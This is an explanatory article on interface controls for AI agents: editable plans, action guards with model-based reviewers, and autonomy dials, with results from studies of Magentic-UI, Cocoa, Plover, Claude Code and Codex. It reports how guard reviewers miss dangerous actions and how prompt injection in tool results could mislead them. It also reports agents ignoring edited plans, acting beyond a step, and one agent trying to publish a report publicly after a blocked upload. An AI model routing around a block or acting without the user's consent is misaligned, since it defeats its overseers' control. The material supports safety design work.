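# Editable Plans, Action Guards and Autonomy Dials for Controlling AI Agents

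## What the three controls are and why agents need them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions with tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Users need some way to steer an agent, but approving every click can take up the time the agent was supposed to save. Editable plans, action guards and autonomy dials are three interface controls that let users steer with fewer decisions. An editable plan is a list of steps that the user can change and the agent then follows. An action guard is a check that runs before an action and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. An autonomy dial is a setting that lets the user choose in advance which actions the agent may take without asking.

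### From a request to an action

There is no settled definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products without choosing a definition. To be included, a product had to, among other things, make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools and have write access to a computer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that the user sets.

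An agent's language model only produces text, and the software around it carries out some of that text as actions. Given a request, the model generates a series of steps and then a tool call, such as an instruction to open a web page. The software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which generates the next call. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished.

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that operates a browser, runs code and handles files, shows users these stages. The paper *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a spreadsheet of the latest papers on computer use. The plan has two steps, which are to find the papers and then create the spreadsheet. Finding the papers takes several much smaller actions, which are opening a site, typing keywords, scrolling and clicking.

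Because of this difference in size, agreeing to a step gives the user little control over individual clicks. "Find the papers" is easy to read but gives almost no information about which buttons the agent will press. The agent may also have to change the remaining steps (replanning), for instance if a site is down, and the user's earlier agreement doesn't cover the new steps.

### The trade-off

A chatbot's bad answer often does harm only once a person acts on it, but Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent can do harm directly because it acts on its own output.

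An agent's errors also spread, because each action builds on the results of earlier ones. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, describes a user who asks for a business trip and an agent that plans a holiday, booking scenic flights with several layovers, a luxury resort far from the meeting and guided tours. One question at the start would have prevented all of this. In another scenario, an agent told to free space on a server deletes project documents that the user had meant to look through first, a single error that may be irreversible. IMDA therefore counts the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine its risk, along with the range of actions it can take and its level of autonomy.

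Asking the user every time can also fail, because important messages get lost among routine ones. In another scenario from Bansal and colleagues, an agent manages someone's social media accounts and reports every draft, schedule change and trend in the statistics. One of its dozens of notices is about a post it has moved to the day of a sensitive industry event. The user misses the notice, the post looks tone-deaf and a backlash follows.

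These examples are invented and are not evidence of how often such things happen, but they show the trade-off a designer faces. A question is worth asking, roughly, when the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs the attention it takes. The designer has to guess at both, and they are not independent, because a user who has answered forty prompts probably reads the forty-first less carefully than the first. This decline is called approval fatigue. If it is strong enough, an extra trivial question makes the next important one less useful, so an interface that asks more questions can protect the user less.

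People also have limited time to oversee agents. IMDA expects continuous human oversight of all agent workflows to become impractical at scale. Mozannar and colleagues designed Magentic-UI so that one person can run several tasks at once, and they name people's capacity to oversee all the agents as the main limiting factor.

Commercial products strike this balance differently. According to public documentation collected by Staufer and colleagues, by the end of 2025 three agents for developers asked for explicit confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk moments such as logins and payments. Two of the five browser agents in the catalogue, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave the user no easy way to step in between the request and the end of the task. Staufer and colleagues did not test whether the products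 behaved as documented.

### What the user decides with each control

Victor Yocco's *Designing For Agentic AI*, a 2026 article for interface designers, gives the example of an agent that has to rebook a trip after the airline cancels the flight. With an editable plan, the user sees before any work starts that the agent intends to book the next direct flight and email the new itinerary to an assistant, and replaces the flight with an evening train. With an action guard, the agent works until it is about to pay for the ticket, and the software then asks the user to approve the purchase. With an autonomy dial, the user decided weeks earlier that the agent may search for flights and warn the hotel by itself but has to ask before it spends money.

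Users decide the course of the work with an editable plan, whether one action may happen with an action guard, and which kinds of action require their approval with an autonomy dial. These decisions also differ in how much the user knows when making them. Someone who sets a dial knows nothing yet about the particular case. For example, a flight that the airline will later cancel may not be on the calendar yet. When answering an approval prompt, the user knows exactly what the agent is about to do, but sees only that one action and perhaps not the reasoning behind it.

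Unlike the other two controls, an editable plan also lets the user add their own knowledge. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, an agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop plans to look on Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger, and changes that step. A button that offers only "allow" and "refuse" would let the user stop the Amazon purchase, but not tell the agent where to go instead.

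In practice the controls overlap. A guard needs a rule for which actions to stop, and a dial is one way for the user to set that rule. Microsoft's launch post, *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, explains that the system's guards normally request approval before actions the software classifies as irreversible, and that the user can set them to request approval before every action.

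The three controls differ from limits on what the agent can access. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning the tools and permissions it has, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself what to do with them. An agent without access to a payment card cannot buy the wrong ticket, whatever its autonomy dial is set to. Access limits need no attention from the user once they are in place, but they also block purchases the user would have wanted.

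### Three things that people call a single confirmation

The usual alternative to these controls is a single confirmation step, where the user approves once and the agent does the rest. Whether fine-grained control is better depends on what the user confirms, which can be the plan before work starts, one critical action along the way, or the finished result. Magentic-UI includes all three kinds of confirmation: an "Accept Plan" button, a request to approve or reject a risky action, and a final answer that the user can trace back through the agent's actions.

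An agent is easiest to correct when the user reviews its plan, because it has not yet spent minutes or hours on the wrong thing. Mozannar and colleagues hypothesise that effort at this stage saves effort later and raises the chance of success. But the user is approving only what the agent intends to do, and cannot yet see what it will run into. Bansal and colleagues imagine a shopping agent whose plan to compare prices at several stores is sensible when the user approves it, but the cheapest store turns out not to ship until next month.

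A prompt before a critical action gives the user something concrete to approve, such as buying a particular ticket with a particular card. It works only if the designer has guessed correctly which actions are critical. Payments and logins are easy to guess. But in another of Bansal and colleagues' examples, an agent booking a flight also signs the user up for a new credit card to get a better deal. A guard that checks only for payments might well miss the card application. Even a well-placed prompt comes late, so a user who refuses the wrong ticket avoids paying for it but still loses the half hour the agent spent finding it.

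In confirm-at-end, the user checks only the finished result. This lets the user judge the actual outcome instead of a forecast of it, and it may be enough control for a draft or a chart, which the user can simply throw away. It comes too late for a sent email or a deleted file. Checking whether the agent did the job can also take considerable effort. Bansal and colleagues mention a literature survey that arrives as a 100-page report and may contain invented references. The result may also be fine while the side effects are not, as in the credit card example, where the flight is the right one.

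A study that compares editable plans with confirm-at-end therefore measures something different from a study that compares them with one click on "Accept Plan", and the results of one do not apply to the other. Likewise, users' opinions of one control do not apply to another. In an early test described in the University of Washington's *Designing AI agents that know when to step back*, one participant wanted "some oversight on what the agent is planning before execution" but also called the strictest setting too annoying because it required approving everything. This is only one person's remark, but it combines a request to see the plan with a complaint about approving actions, and a survey question about "confirmations" in general would have lumped the two together.

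### Where the names come from

Microsoft used "co-planning" and "action guards" as feature names when it released Magentic-UI in May 2025. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) had already applied co-planning to a document editor for scientists, in which the user edits an agent's proposed steps and assigns each one to the agent or to themselves. Mozannar and colleagues cite Cocoa as a forerunner and treat co-planning as a common, broad term that covers clarifying questions before the work as well as plans the user can edit, so an editable plan is one form of co-planning.

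Even Microsoft uses "action guard" in two slightly different senses. In the launch post, action guards are the permission requests that the user sees. In the paper, the action guard is the component that checks every proposed action and determines whether a request is necessary. The paper's meaning is more useful because it also covers cases where the guard correctly allows a harmless action, such as scrolling, without a request.

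Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, described a form of autonomy dial, "what I call the autonomy slider", in a June 2025 keynote at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which published it as a video (Karpathy (2025), in *Software Is Changing (Again)*). His main example was the code editor Cursor, where a programmer can accept a suggested completion, have the model rewrite a selected passage or a whole file, or let it work across the entire project. The search service Perplexity offers a similar range, from a quick search to "deep research" that returns results ten minutes later. The slider in these examples sets how much work the user hands over, but not which actions require the user's approval. A programmer who gives Cursor the whole project might still want it to ask before deleting anything. Karpathy also applied the phrase to Tesla's driver assistance, where the company's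 engineers automated more of the driving over several years.

Yocco's "Autonomy Dial" is closer to a permission setting. The user chooses how independently the agent may act, ideally with a separate setting for each type of task, so an email assistant could have one for scheduling meetings and another for sending messages. Yocco calls plan review the "Intent Preview".

Researchers use "level of autonomy" even more loosely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and treats the level as the developer's design decision. Staufer and colleagues rate existing products on that scale and find that most cover a range of levels. ChatGPT, for instance, uses a single chat window for everything from answering questions to acting on websites, and they warn that users may not anticipate which requests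 will trigger real actions. A level in this sense describes how a product behaves, whether or not the user can adjust it.

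## How editable plans work

Correcting a plan early helps little if the user can't judge the steps or the agent doesn't follow the revised plan. Magentic-UI is a useful example because Mozannar and colleagues describe its planner stage by stage.

### From the request to an accepted plan

Magentic-UI is a team of agents. One of them, the Orchestrator, communicates with the user and assigns work to the others. WebSurfer operates the browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer opens and converts files. The Orchestrator first checks whether a request is clear enough to plan for and, if it isn't, asks the user a specific question.

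The Orchestrator then writes the plan, and can search the web or consult saved plans from earlier tasks to do so. Each step has an agent's name, a title and details. In the plan for the spreadsheet of computer-use papers, the first step names WebSurfer, and its details give the search keywords. The second names Coder, and its details list the columns (title, authors, date, abstract and link). Problems often show up only in the details. For example, someone who also wanted citation counts could tell they were missing from the list of columns, but not from a title about creating a spreadsheet.

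The user can rewrite the steps in an editor, type a message describing the change, or ask for a new plan, with or without explaining what was wrong with the old one. After an edit, the Orchestrator writes an updated plan and shows it to the user. This repeats until the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept", and no work starts before then. The updated plan may contain changes beyond the user's edit, so the user has to read it again.

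Mozannar and colleagues chose plain sentences over program code for these plans because anyone can change the name of a shop in a sentence, while few users could check a program. A plan written in Python could, however, repeat a step for every shop on a list, do something else if an item is sold out, or run two searches at once. A Magentic-UI plan is a single sequence without branches or parallel steps. A user who wants the train if the flight costs more than €200 can write that into a step's details, but the software relies on the language model to read the sentence and act on it correctly, as it has no separate rule that tests the price.

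### Carrying out the plan

Once the user accepts the plan, the software tracks the current step. In each round, the Orchestrator records in a progress ledger whether the plan needs to change, whether the current step is complete, which agent should act next and what that agent should do. If the plan needs to change, the Orchestrator writes a new one, which the user has to approve. Otherwise, it moves to the next step if the current one is complete, sends the next instruction to the chosen agent and starts another round. After the last step, it writes the final answer.

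In one of Microsoft's safety tests, a fake Chrome update appeared in the middle of a task. Magentic-UI identified it as phishing, wrote a new plan and waited for the user to approve it. Users can also pause the agent and change the remaining steps themselves.

The weak point of this loop is that a language model decides whether a step is complete and whether the plan still fits. An agent that doesn't notice a problem won't go back to the user. In Magentic-UI's benchmark runs on WebGames, a set of browser puzzles that display a password when the agent succeeds, the system replanned in 52.9% of tasks, about as often as it failed. Mozannar and colleagues explain that the agent can tell it isn't finished because it hasn't received the password. The other benchmarks they used have no such signal, so the agent must judge when to stop. Most everyday tasks are probably like those, since websites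 seldom show whether the agent has done what the user wanted.

### Four reasons to plan together

Mozannar and colleagues give four hypotheses about why planning with the user should help. Planning together can clarify an ambiguous request before the agent spends time on the wrong interpretation. It can draw on the user's knowledge of how to do the task, as in the laptop charger example, where the request was clear but the method was not. In some fields, the user may be a better planner than the agent. A user who has seen the plan may also be able to watch the work less closely, helped by a progress bar that shows how many steps are complete.

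The fourth benefit depends most on the agent following the plan. A clearer goal can help even if the agent pursues it differently, but a user who stops watching because the plan seemed sensible is worse off than before if the agent departs from it.

Planning also takes effort, which is more worthwhile if the task recurs. Magentic-UI can turn a completed task into a saved plan, which the user can edit and run again, for example to book the same shuttle every week. Its plans are mostly short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks and a maximum of nine. Mozannar and colleagues warn that editing may become too much work as plans grow, and suggest nested plans or marking the steps that need the user's attention.

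### Sharing the steps and repairing the plan

Cocoa, the document editor for scientists, gives the user a larger share of the work. A researcher highlights a question in their notes, and the agent proposes several plans. The researcher picks one, which becomes a bulleted list in the document. A switch on each step assigns it to the agent or the researcher. For example, the researcher might choose the starting papers but leave the search for papers to the agent. The agent stops and waits when it reaches a step assigned to the researcher.

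Feng and colleagues borrowed much of this design from computational notebooks, documents in which programmers run code one block at a time and look at each result. Cocoa's user can likewise run the whole plan or one step at a time, and can correct a result before the next step uses it, such as by deleting irrelevant papers from a list. Magentic-UI's plan editor changes only the instructions, whereas Cocoa also lets the user steer the agent by editing its findings.

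Editing one step of a plan can invalidate later steps. For example, a plan might find some papers and then search for related ones. If the user changes the first step to list prominent authors instead, the second step has no papers to start from. Cocoa detects this, removes the later steps and writes new ones, so the user doesn't have to repair the whole plan by hand. However, some participants in its trials wanted to keep the old steps because the results were still useful. Feng and colleagues suggest letting plans branch, so that users can try a new direction without losing the old one.

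Plover, a system for agents that operate ordinary desktop software through screenshots, has stricter rules for replacing steps. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan that remains a draft until the user approves it and is locked while the agent carries it out. Any revision during the work appears as a proposal beside the current plan, with a short summary of the differences, and takes effect only if the user approves it. Plover also displays "derived constraints", a summary of what the software has inferred about the user's wishes, where a user might spot a misunderstanding that no single step reveals. A branching history records each approved version and the reason for it.

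Plover's planner can revise one pending step, a short run of them or all of them, but it can never change completed steps. Cocoa lets the user rerun an earlier step. The difference suits the work each system does, since repeating a literature search is harmless but submitting a form twice may not be.

In Plover, the user can revise the plan by editing it, typing an instruction or drawing on the screenshot to show which button they mean. The software can also revise the plan when the agent seems stuck. Plover treats the agent as stuck only if it keeps repeating the same actions and the screen barely changes. Either sign alone could have a harmless cause, since some clicks need a second try and some pages load slowly.

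But protecting the list of completed steps does not protect the user's data. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who postpones a briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, while a flight booking has to stay the same. They argue that a list of actions cannot express the requirement to keep the booking unchanged. Their alternative, TaskVM, shows the values the user wants, the facts that must stay the same and what the applications currently display. A separate call to the model then checks new screenshots before the task counts as finished.

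In their automated test of 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21, an agent that acted directly in 18 and an agent that wrote a plan first in 17. All three used GPT-5.6. The planning agent sometimes altered neighbouring form fields when it replanned, which is the kind of side effect that Yang and colleagues have in mind. But gaps of three or four tasks could easily be due to chance, and TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent. The test gives some reason to doubt that writing a plan improves results by itself, but it gives no evidence about plans that users correct, because nobody edited the planning agent's plans. A user could write "leave the flight alone" into an editable plan, but an agent might not follow it and, without something like TaskVM's check, the user might not find out.

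Commercial products have offered parts of this design. GitHub's Copilot Workspace let programmers edit a plan directly until its technical preview closed in May 2025. OpenAI's deep research tool, which searches the web and writes a report, asks clarifying questions before it starts. Google's version shows a plan and rewrites it if the user asks for changes. Feng and colleagues object that users of these research tools cannot steer the research once it begins, so someone who dislikes the agent's sources has to run the whole job again.

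A coding agent's plan may come from its developer rather than the user. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-agent, OpenHands and Trae agent, which fix software bugs, have a standard plan in their system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The plan is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and test the patch. This may well improve the work, but the user doesn't get to approve or change the plan.

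### What the developers' own tests found

Magentic-UI's most impressive result comes from a test without human users. GAIA is a benchmark of tasks that require web searches, file reading or code, such as computing a check digit from an entry in a botanical database. In 2025, Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI on 162 of these tasks, with a language model acting as the user. The simulated user commented on the plan, helped when the agents got stuck, and gave its own answer if they produced none.

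The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and completed 30.3% of the tasks alone. They completed 51.9% with a simulated user that also ran on GPT-4o but had GAIA's notes on each task, including a human-written solution plan. They completed 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, o4-mini, but lacked the notes.

The rise from 30.3% to 51.9% can't be credited to the editable plan alone, because the simulated user did much more than comment on plans. The agents asked the informed version of this user for help during 10% of tasks, and the user's own answer served as the final answer in 18%. If the agents alone would have failed every task in that 18%, and the simulated user answered all of them correctly, its answers would account for 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. The true share is probably smaller, but the published figures are not detailed enough to calculate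 it. The informed user also gave away the answer in 6% of the tasks that the agents did answer.

A fairer test of planning would let the simulated user comment on the plan and then give no further help. Magentic-UI would allow this, because it has separate settings for joint planning and mid-task help. Mozannar and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since real people can step in whenever they like. That may be right for people who know as much as the GAIA notes contain, but it is less plausible for someone who asked the agent because they didn't know how to find the answer.

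Sixteen researchers, mostly PhD students, tested Cocoa by working on open questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chat window connected to the same underlying agent. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for chat, and no participant rated Cocoa lower. The median for ease of use was 4 for Cocoa and 4.5 for chat. This difference was not significant, but a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest one. The median rating for how useful the results were was 3.5 for both.

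With Cocoa, participants spent 34% of the session reading the agent's output, compared with 54% in the chat condition. They spent 15% working on results with the agent, compared with 3% asking the chat agent to change its output. Across 86 completed steps, they made 28 edits to steps and 15 reassignments, so they left most of the agent's proposals alone. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the chat window differed from Cocoa in several ways. The ratings therefore can't separate the value of an editable plan from the value of running it step by step or correcting intermediate results.

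Most participants in the lab gave every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and some for lack of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, typically strategic decisions, close reading and writing arguments. One participant often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main new idea and they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before. The field trial had no comparison group and its participants were volunteers, so it shows how willing users divide the work but not whether their research improved.

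Plover's main test examined whether a skilled user can rescue a failed task. Venkatesan and colleagues took 38 computer tasks on which an earlier evaluation had reported failures by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Without help, the agent did not fully succeed on 26 of them. The first author then repeated those 26, making about two corrections per task on average, each in less than half a minute. Results improved on 23 tasks, 17 of which now succeeded fully. These 17 included all ten tasks that had partly succeeded without help. Of the 16 tasks that had failed outright, 7 succeeded fully, 6 succeeded partly and 3 still failed.

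Venkatesan and colleagues call this an upper bound because the person making the corrections had helped build the system. The test also lacked a second unassisted run. All 38 tasks were included because they had failed earlier, yet 12 succeeded without help this time, so some of the other 26 might also have succeeded if run again unassisted. Some corrections were made outside the plan editor. The breakdown of repairs gives counts for typed instructions, marks on screenshots and the software's own recovery steps, but no separate count for direct edits to the plan. A 248-person experiment, discussed later, examines how well ordinary users correct a plan.

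### Where plans break

A plan can fail before the user edits it if its steps are hard to judge. Five of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI complained that its plans were wordy or put several ideas into one step. Shorter steps are quicker to read but give the user less detail to check.

Even a clear plan may have gaps. In a second test, Venkatesan and colleagues had Plover plan and carry out 25 desktop and browser tasks without help, and compared the plans with earlier recordings of the same tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the plans scored 0.97 for having steps the agent could carry out, but only 0.62 for covering the phases of the recorded work and 0.41 for putting them in the same order. A plan that differs from the recording isn't necessarily wrong, particularly since the recordings came from a program that explored the software semi-randomly. Still, a user who checks the steps one at a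 time could approve each of them and miss what the plan leaves out.

A good-looking plan is also a poor predictor of success, at least in one setting. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had a language model grade plans for simulated household tasks on a scale from 0 to 3. The grades were almost unrelated to whether the agent then completed the task (correlations between −0.06 and 0.18). Most of the average grades were above 2.4, which left little room to distinguish between plans. Users may have the same difficulty, because current models write plausible plans whether or not they can carry them out.

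The agent may also ignore an edit. Three participants in the Magentic-UI trial were disappointed that the agent had not adopted their changes, although four others found that it followed plans faithfully. Ignoring an edit may be worse than not allowing edits, because the user then believes the problem is solved.

An approved plan can stop fitting the situation, and late repairs don't always work. Two of the three tasks that Plover's first author could not rescue combined a planning error with later drift away from the task. In both, the agent divided up the work wrongly at the start and built later steps on that mistake, so correcting individual steps could no longer fix it. Venkatesan and colleagues conclude that some failures need intervention during planning. This is a reason to check the first version of a plan carefully, even when the interface allows changes later.

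Finally, an agent may do more than the step describes, as Mozannar and colleagues often found. WebSurfer can take several actions within one step, and can work around an error without reporting back to the Orchestrator. In the credit card example from the previous section, the plan might still read "book the flight", and the user would see that step completed as expected. Magentic-UI therefore also has an action guard, which checks the agent's individual actions.

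### How closely agents follow a plan

Two studies from 2026 tested whether a written plan controls what an agent does by measuring how closely agents followed it. Neither study had a user edit or approve the plan.

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, in which four language models tried to fix real software bugs. They scored each run on the share of planned phases the agent carried out, the share it carried out in the right order, and how far it avoided phases outside the plan. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three. An agent that finds and patches the code but skips the other half of the plan, reproducing the bug and testing the patch, scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.63 overall.

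The models differed in how they followed the plan. Devstral-small usually carried out all four phases in order but added extra ones. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy and kept closer to the plan when it was hard. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance. On a harder set of bugs that the models were less likely to have seen in training, compliance was 13% lower on average.

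In the runs most relevant to editable plans, Liu and colleagues changed the plan, much as a user might. When they deleted the bug-reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced the bug in some runs, while the two DeepSeek models followed the edited plan. When they moved that phase to after the patch, Devstral-small still tended to do it first. Liu and colleagues think the models learned workflows in training that compete with the written plan. If so, the edits that matter most, those that change what the model would otherwise do, are less likely to take effect.

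An agent that follows every instruction will also follow the user's mistakes, so obedience doesn't always improve the result. All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without a plan, but a plan with a missing phase could be worse than none. This was partly because DeepSeek-R1 began to produce malformed tool calls. Each model also fixed a few bugs only when it had no plan. For those bugs, the standard plan had led it to write a faulty test, which it then kept failing.

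A long run fills the model's input with code and error messages, and the plan at the top may lose influence. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs, although compliance with the plan improved clearly only for DeepSeek-V3.

Oota and colleagues studied whether agents follow plans they wrote themselves. The software gave each agent its plan as text and then let it act freely. A run counted as faithful if the agent carried out all the checkable steps in order, even if it took extra actions in between. On household tasks, bug fixing and one of two web benchmarks, between 12% and 45% of runs were faithful, depending on the model and the benchmark. On the other web benchmark, WebArena, between 42% and 68% were. Runs with longer plans were much less likely to be faithful. On household tasks, the share was 37% to 50% for plans with four or five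 steps, 5% to 21% for six or seven, and about 1% or less for eight to ten.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Oota and colleagues compared their automatic check with the judgements of two people on 100 runs and found only fair agreement (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The two people agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35). Liu and colleagues, who sorted actions into broad phases such as patching and testing, had a kappa of 0.99. So people may disagree about whether an agent carried out a particular sentence of a plan, even though they can easily tell whether it tested its patch. A user who tries to hold an agent to its plan will have the same problem. Both studies used small or older models, and the strongest agents of late 2026 may do better.

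Software can enforce a plan instead of relying on the model to remember it. Magentic-UI partly does this by tracking the steps and giving out instructions for one step at a time, so the rates for agents that act freely don't directly apply to it. Oota and colleagues tested several forms of enforcement. Their main result was a rise from 48% to 92% on household tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4, but that method tried several plans and kept the best attempt. The method closest to Magentic-UI's carries out one step, looks at the result and revises the remaining steps. It reached 63%. On WebArena, this method did slightly worse than free action for two of the three models. DeepSeek-V4, for example, completed 39% of tasks with it and 47% without.

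## How action guards work

Action guards cover the choices that a plan leaves open, such as which button to press or which file to delete. A guard can rely on a fixed rule, a language model or the user to determine whether an action goes ahead, and Magentic-UI's guard combines all three.

### One action through Magentic-UI's guard

The developer labels every type of action in Magentic-UI in advance as one of three kinds: always irreversible, maybe irreversible or never irreversible. Mozannar and colleagues give uploading a file as an example of an always irreversible action. A user can't reliably take back a file once another website has it, so the guard pauses the agent until the user approves or rejects the upload. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so the agent can do it without approval.

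Clicking a button may be irreversible, since it could open a menu or place an order. The guard sends the proposed click to a separate language model, the judge, to check. If the judge flags the click as needing approval, the user gets the same kind of prompt as for an upload. Otherwise the click goes ahead.

Labels take little compute and are predictable, but they apply to a type of action regardless of the particular case, so an upload triggers a prompt even if the user asked for exactly that upload a minute earlier. The judge can take the case into account but is sometimes wrong. On the web, people pay, subscribe, send and delete by clicking, so most of the hard cases go to the judge. These include the credit card application from the flight-booking example, which a judge at least has a chance of catching.

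Magentic-UI also has a simpler check based on websites. Users can list the sites that WebSurfer may visit, and it then needs their approval to visit any other.

### Replacing the user with a model

Magentic-UI's judge only decides whether to ask the user, who still decides whether the action happens. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a model can also decide whether the action happens. Claude Code used to ask before every command and file change by default, and users accepted 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode, launched in March 2026, gives most of these decisions to an automated reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a compromise between frequent prompts and an existing option that skips all checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that it became the default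 for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode still applies fixed rules first. It always allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review them later with version control, which records every change to the code. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

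Users can write rules that always allow certain commands. Auto mode keeps narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter. It sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any program, because they would keep the reviewer from checking the commands that can do the most damage.

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to block when in doubt gives a quick yes-or-no answer. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage seldom runs.

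At both stages, the model compares the action with more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, trust unknown sources, bypass reviews or affect other people's work. It then considers a short list of exceptions and what the user has asked for. Anthropic set a strict standard for user authorisation, under which anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on the same code) doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

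Users can change the blocking rules and exceptions, and specify which servers and accounts belong to them. Anthropic has since added hard denials, which even an explicit request can't override. The main one covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denials.

The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It left out the results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions (an attack called prompt injection), which could mislead the reviewer too. The reviewer therefore lacks some facts. If the agent cancels job abc123, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent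 found that ID in a search or made it up. A separate check scans tool results for hostile instructions and adds a warning to what the agent reads.

The agent normally handles a block without interrupting the user. It receives the refusal and the reason, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer stopped it, and the agent asked the user what to do next. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. If a script started the agent and no user is present to answer, Claude Code ends the run.

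### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar reviewer that checks fewer actions. By default, Codex runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It must request approval to do more, such as use the network. These requests go to the user by default, according to OpenAI's description of the settings. Turning on auto-review sends them to a second Codex agent instead, without loosening the sandbox, as OpenAI explains in the Codex documentation page *Auto-review*.

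*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

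Codex's reviewer has more information than Claude Code's. It receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look things up without changing anything. OpenAI has therefore accepted some of the exposure to hostile text that Anthropic tried to avoid.

The two products also handle repeated refusals differently. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

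### Misses and false alarms

A guard can err by letting a dangerous action through, which is a miss, or by stopping a harmless one, which is a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the guard lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops.

Most of a guard's alarms can be false even when its error rates are low. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% for auto mode in March 2026. If an agent took 10,000 actions and 10 of them were dangerous, a guard with those rates would catch about 8 of the dangerous actions and stop about 40 harmless ones. Only about 8 of its 48 alarms, or one in six, would be justified.

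In general, if p is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are justified is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

With the same error rates, about one action in 200 would have to be dangerous for half of the alarms to be justified. A guard that asked for approval of all 10,000 actions would do far worse, since only one prompt in a thousand would concern a dangerous action. The figure of 10 dangerous actions is invented, but most alarms will be false whenever dangerous actions are rare, which is why someone who has seen many prompts reasonably expects the next one to be harmless.

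Designers can usually reduce false alarms only by accepting more misses, and vice versa. Auto mode's quick first stage alone would have a miss rate of 6.6% and a false alarm rate of 8.5%, or about 850 false alarms in the example. The second stage removes about 810 of them but lets about one more dangerous action through. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm that action would do.

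How strict a guard should be also depends on the effect of a false alarm. In Magentic-UI a false alarm interrupts the user, while in auto mode the agent usually just has to try again. The best argument for letting the agent continue after a block is that the reviewer can then be stricter than a guard that interrupts someone every time.

### What the developers measured

Anthropic calculated the 0.4% false alarm rate from 10,000 real actions by Claude Code in its employees' work. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to notice. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, the miss rate was 5.7%.

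In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Judging consent is harder than recognising a destructive command because it depends on what the user meant. Anthropic considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully.

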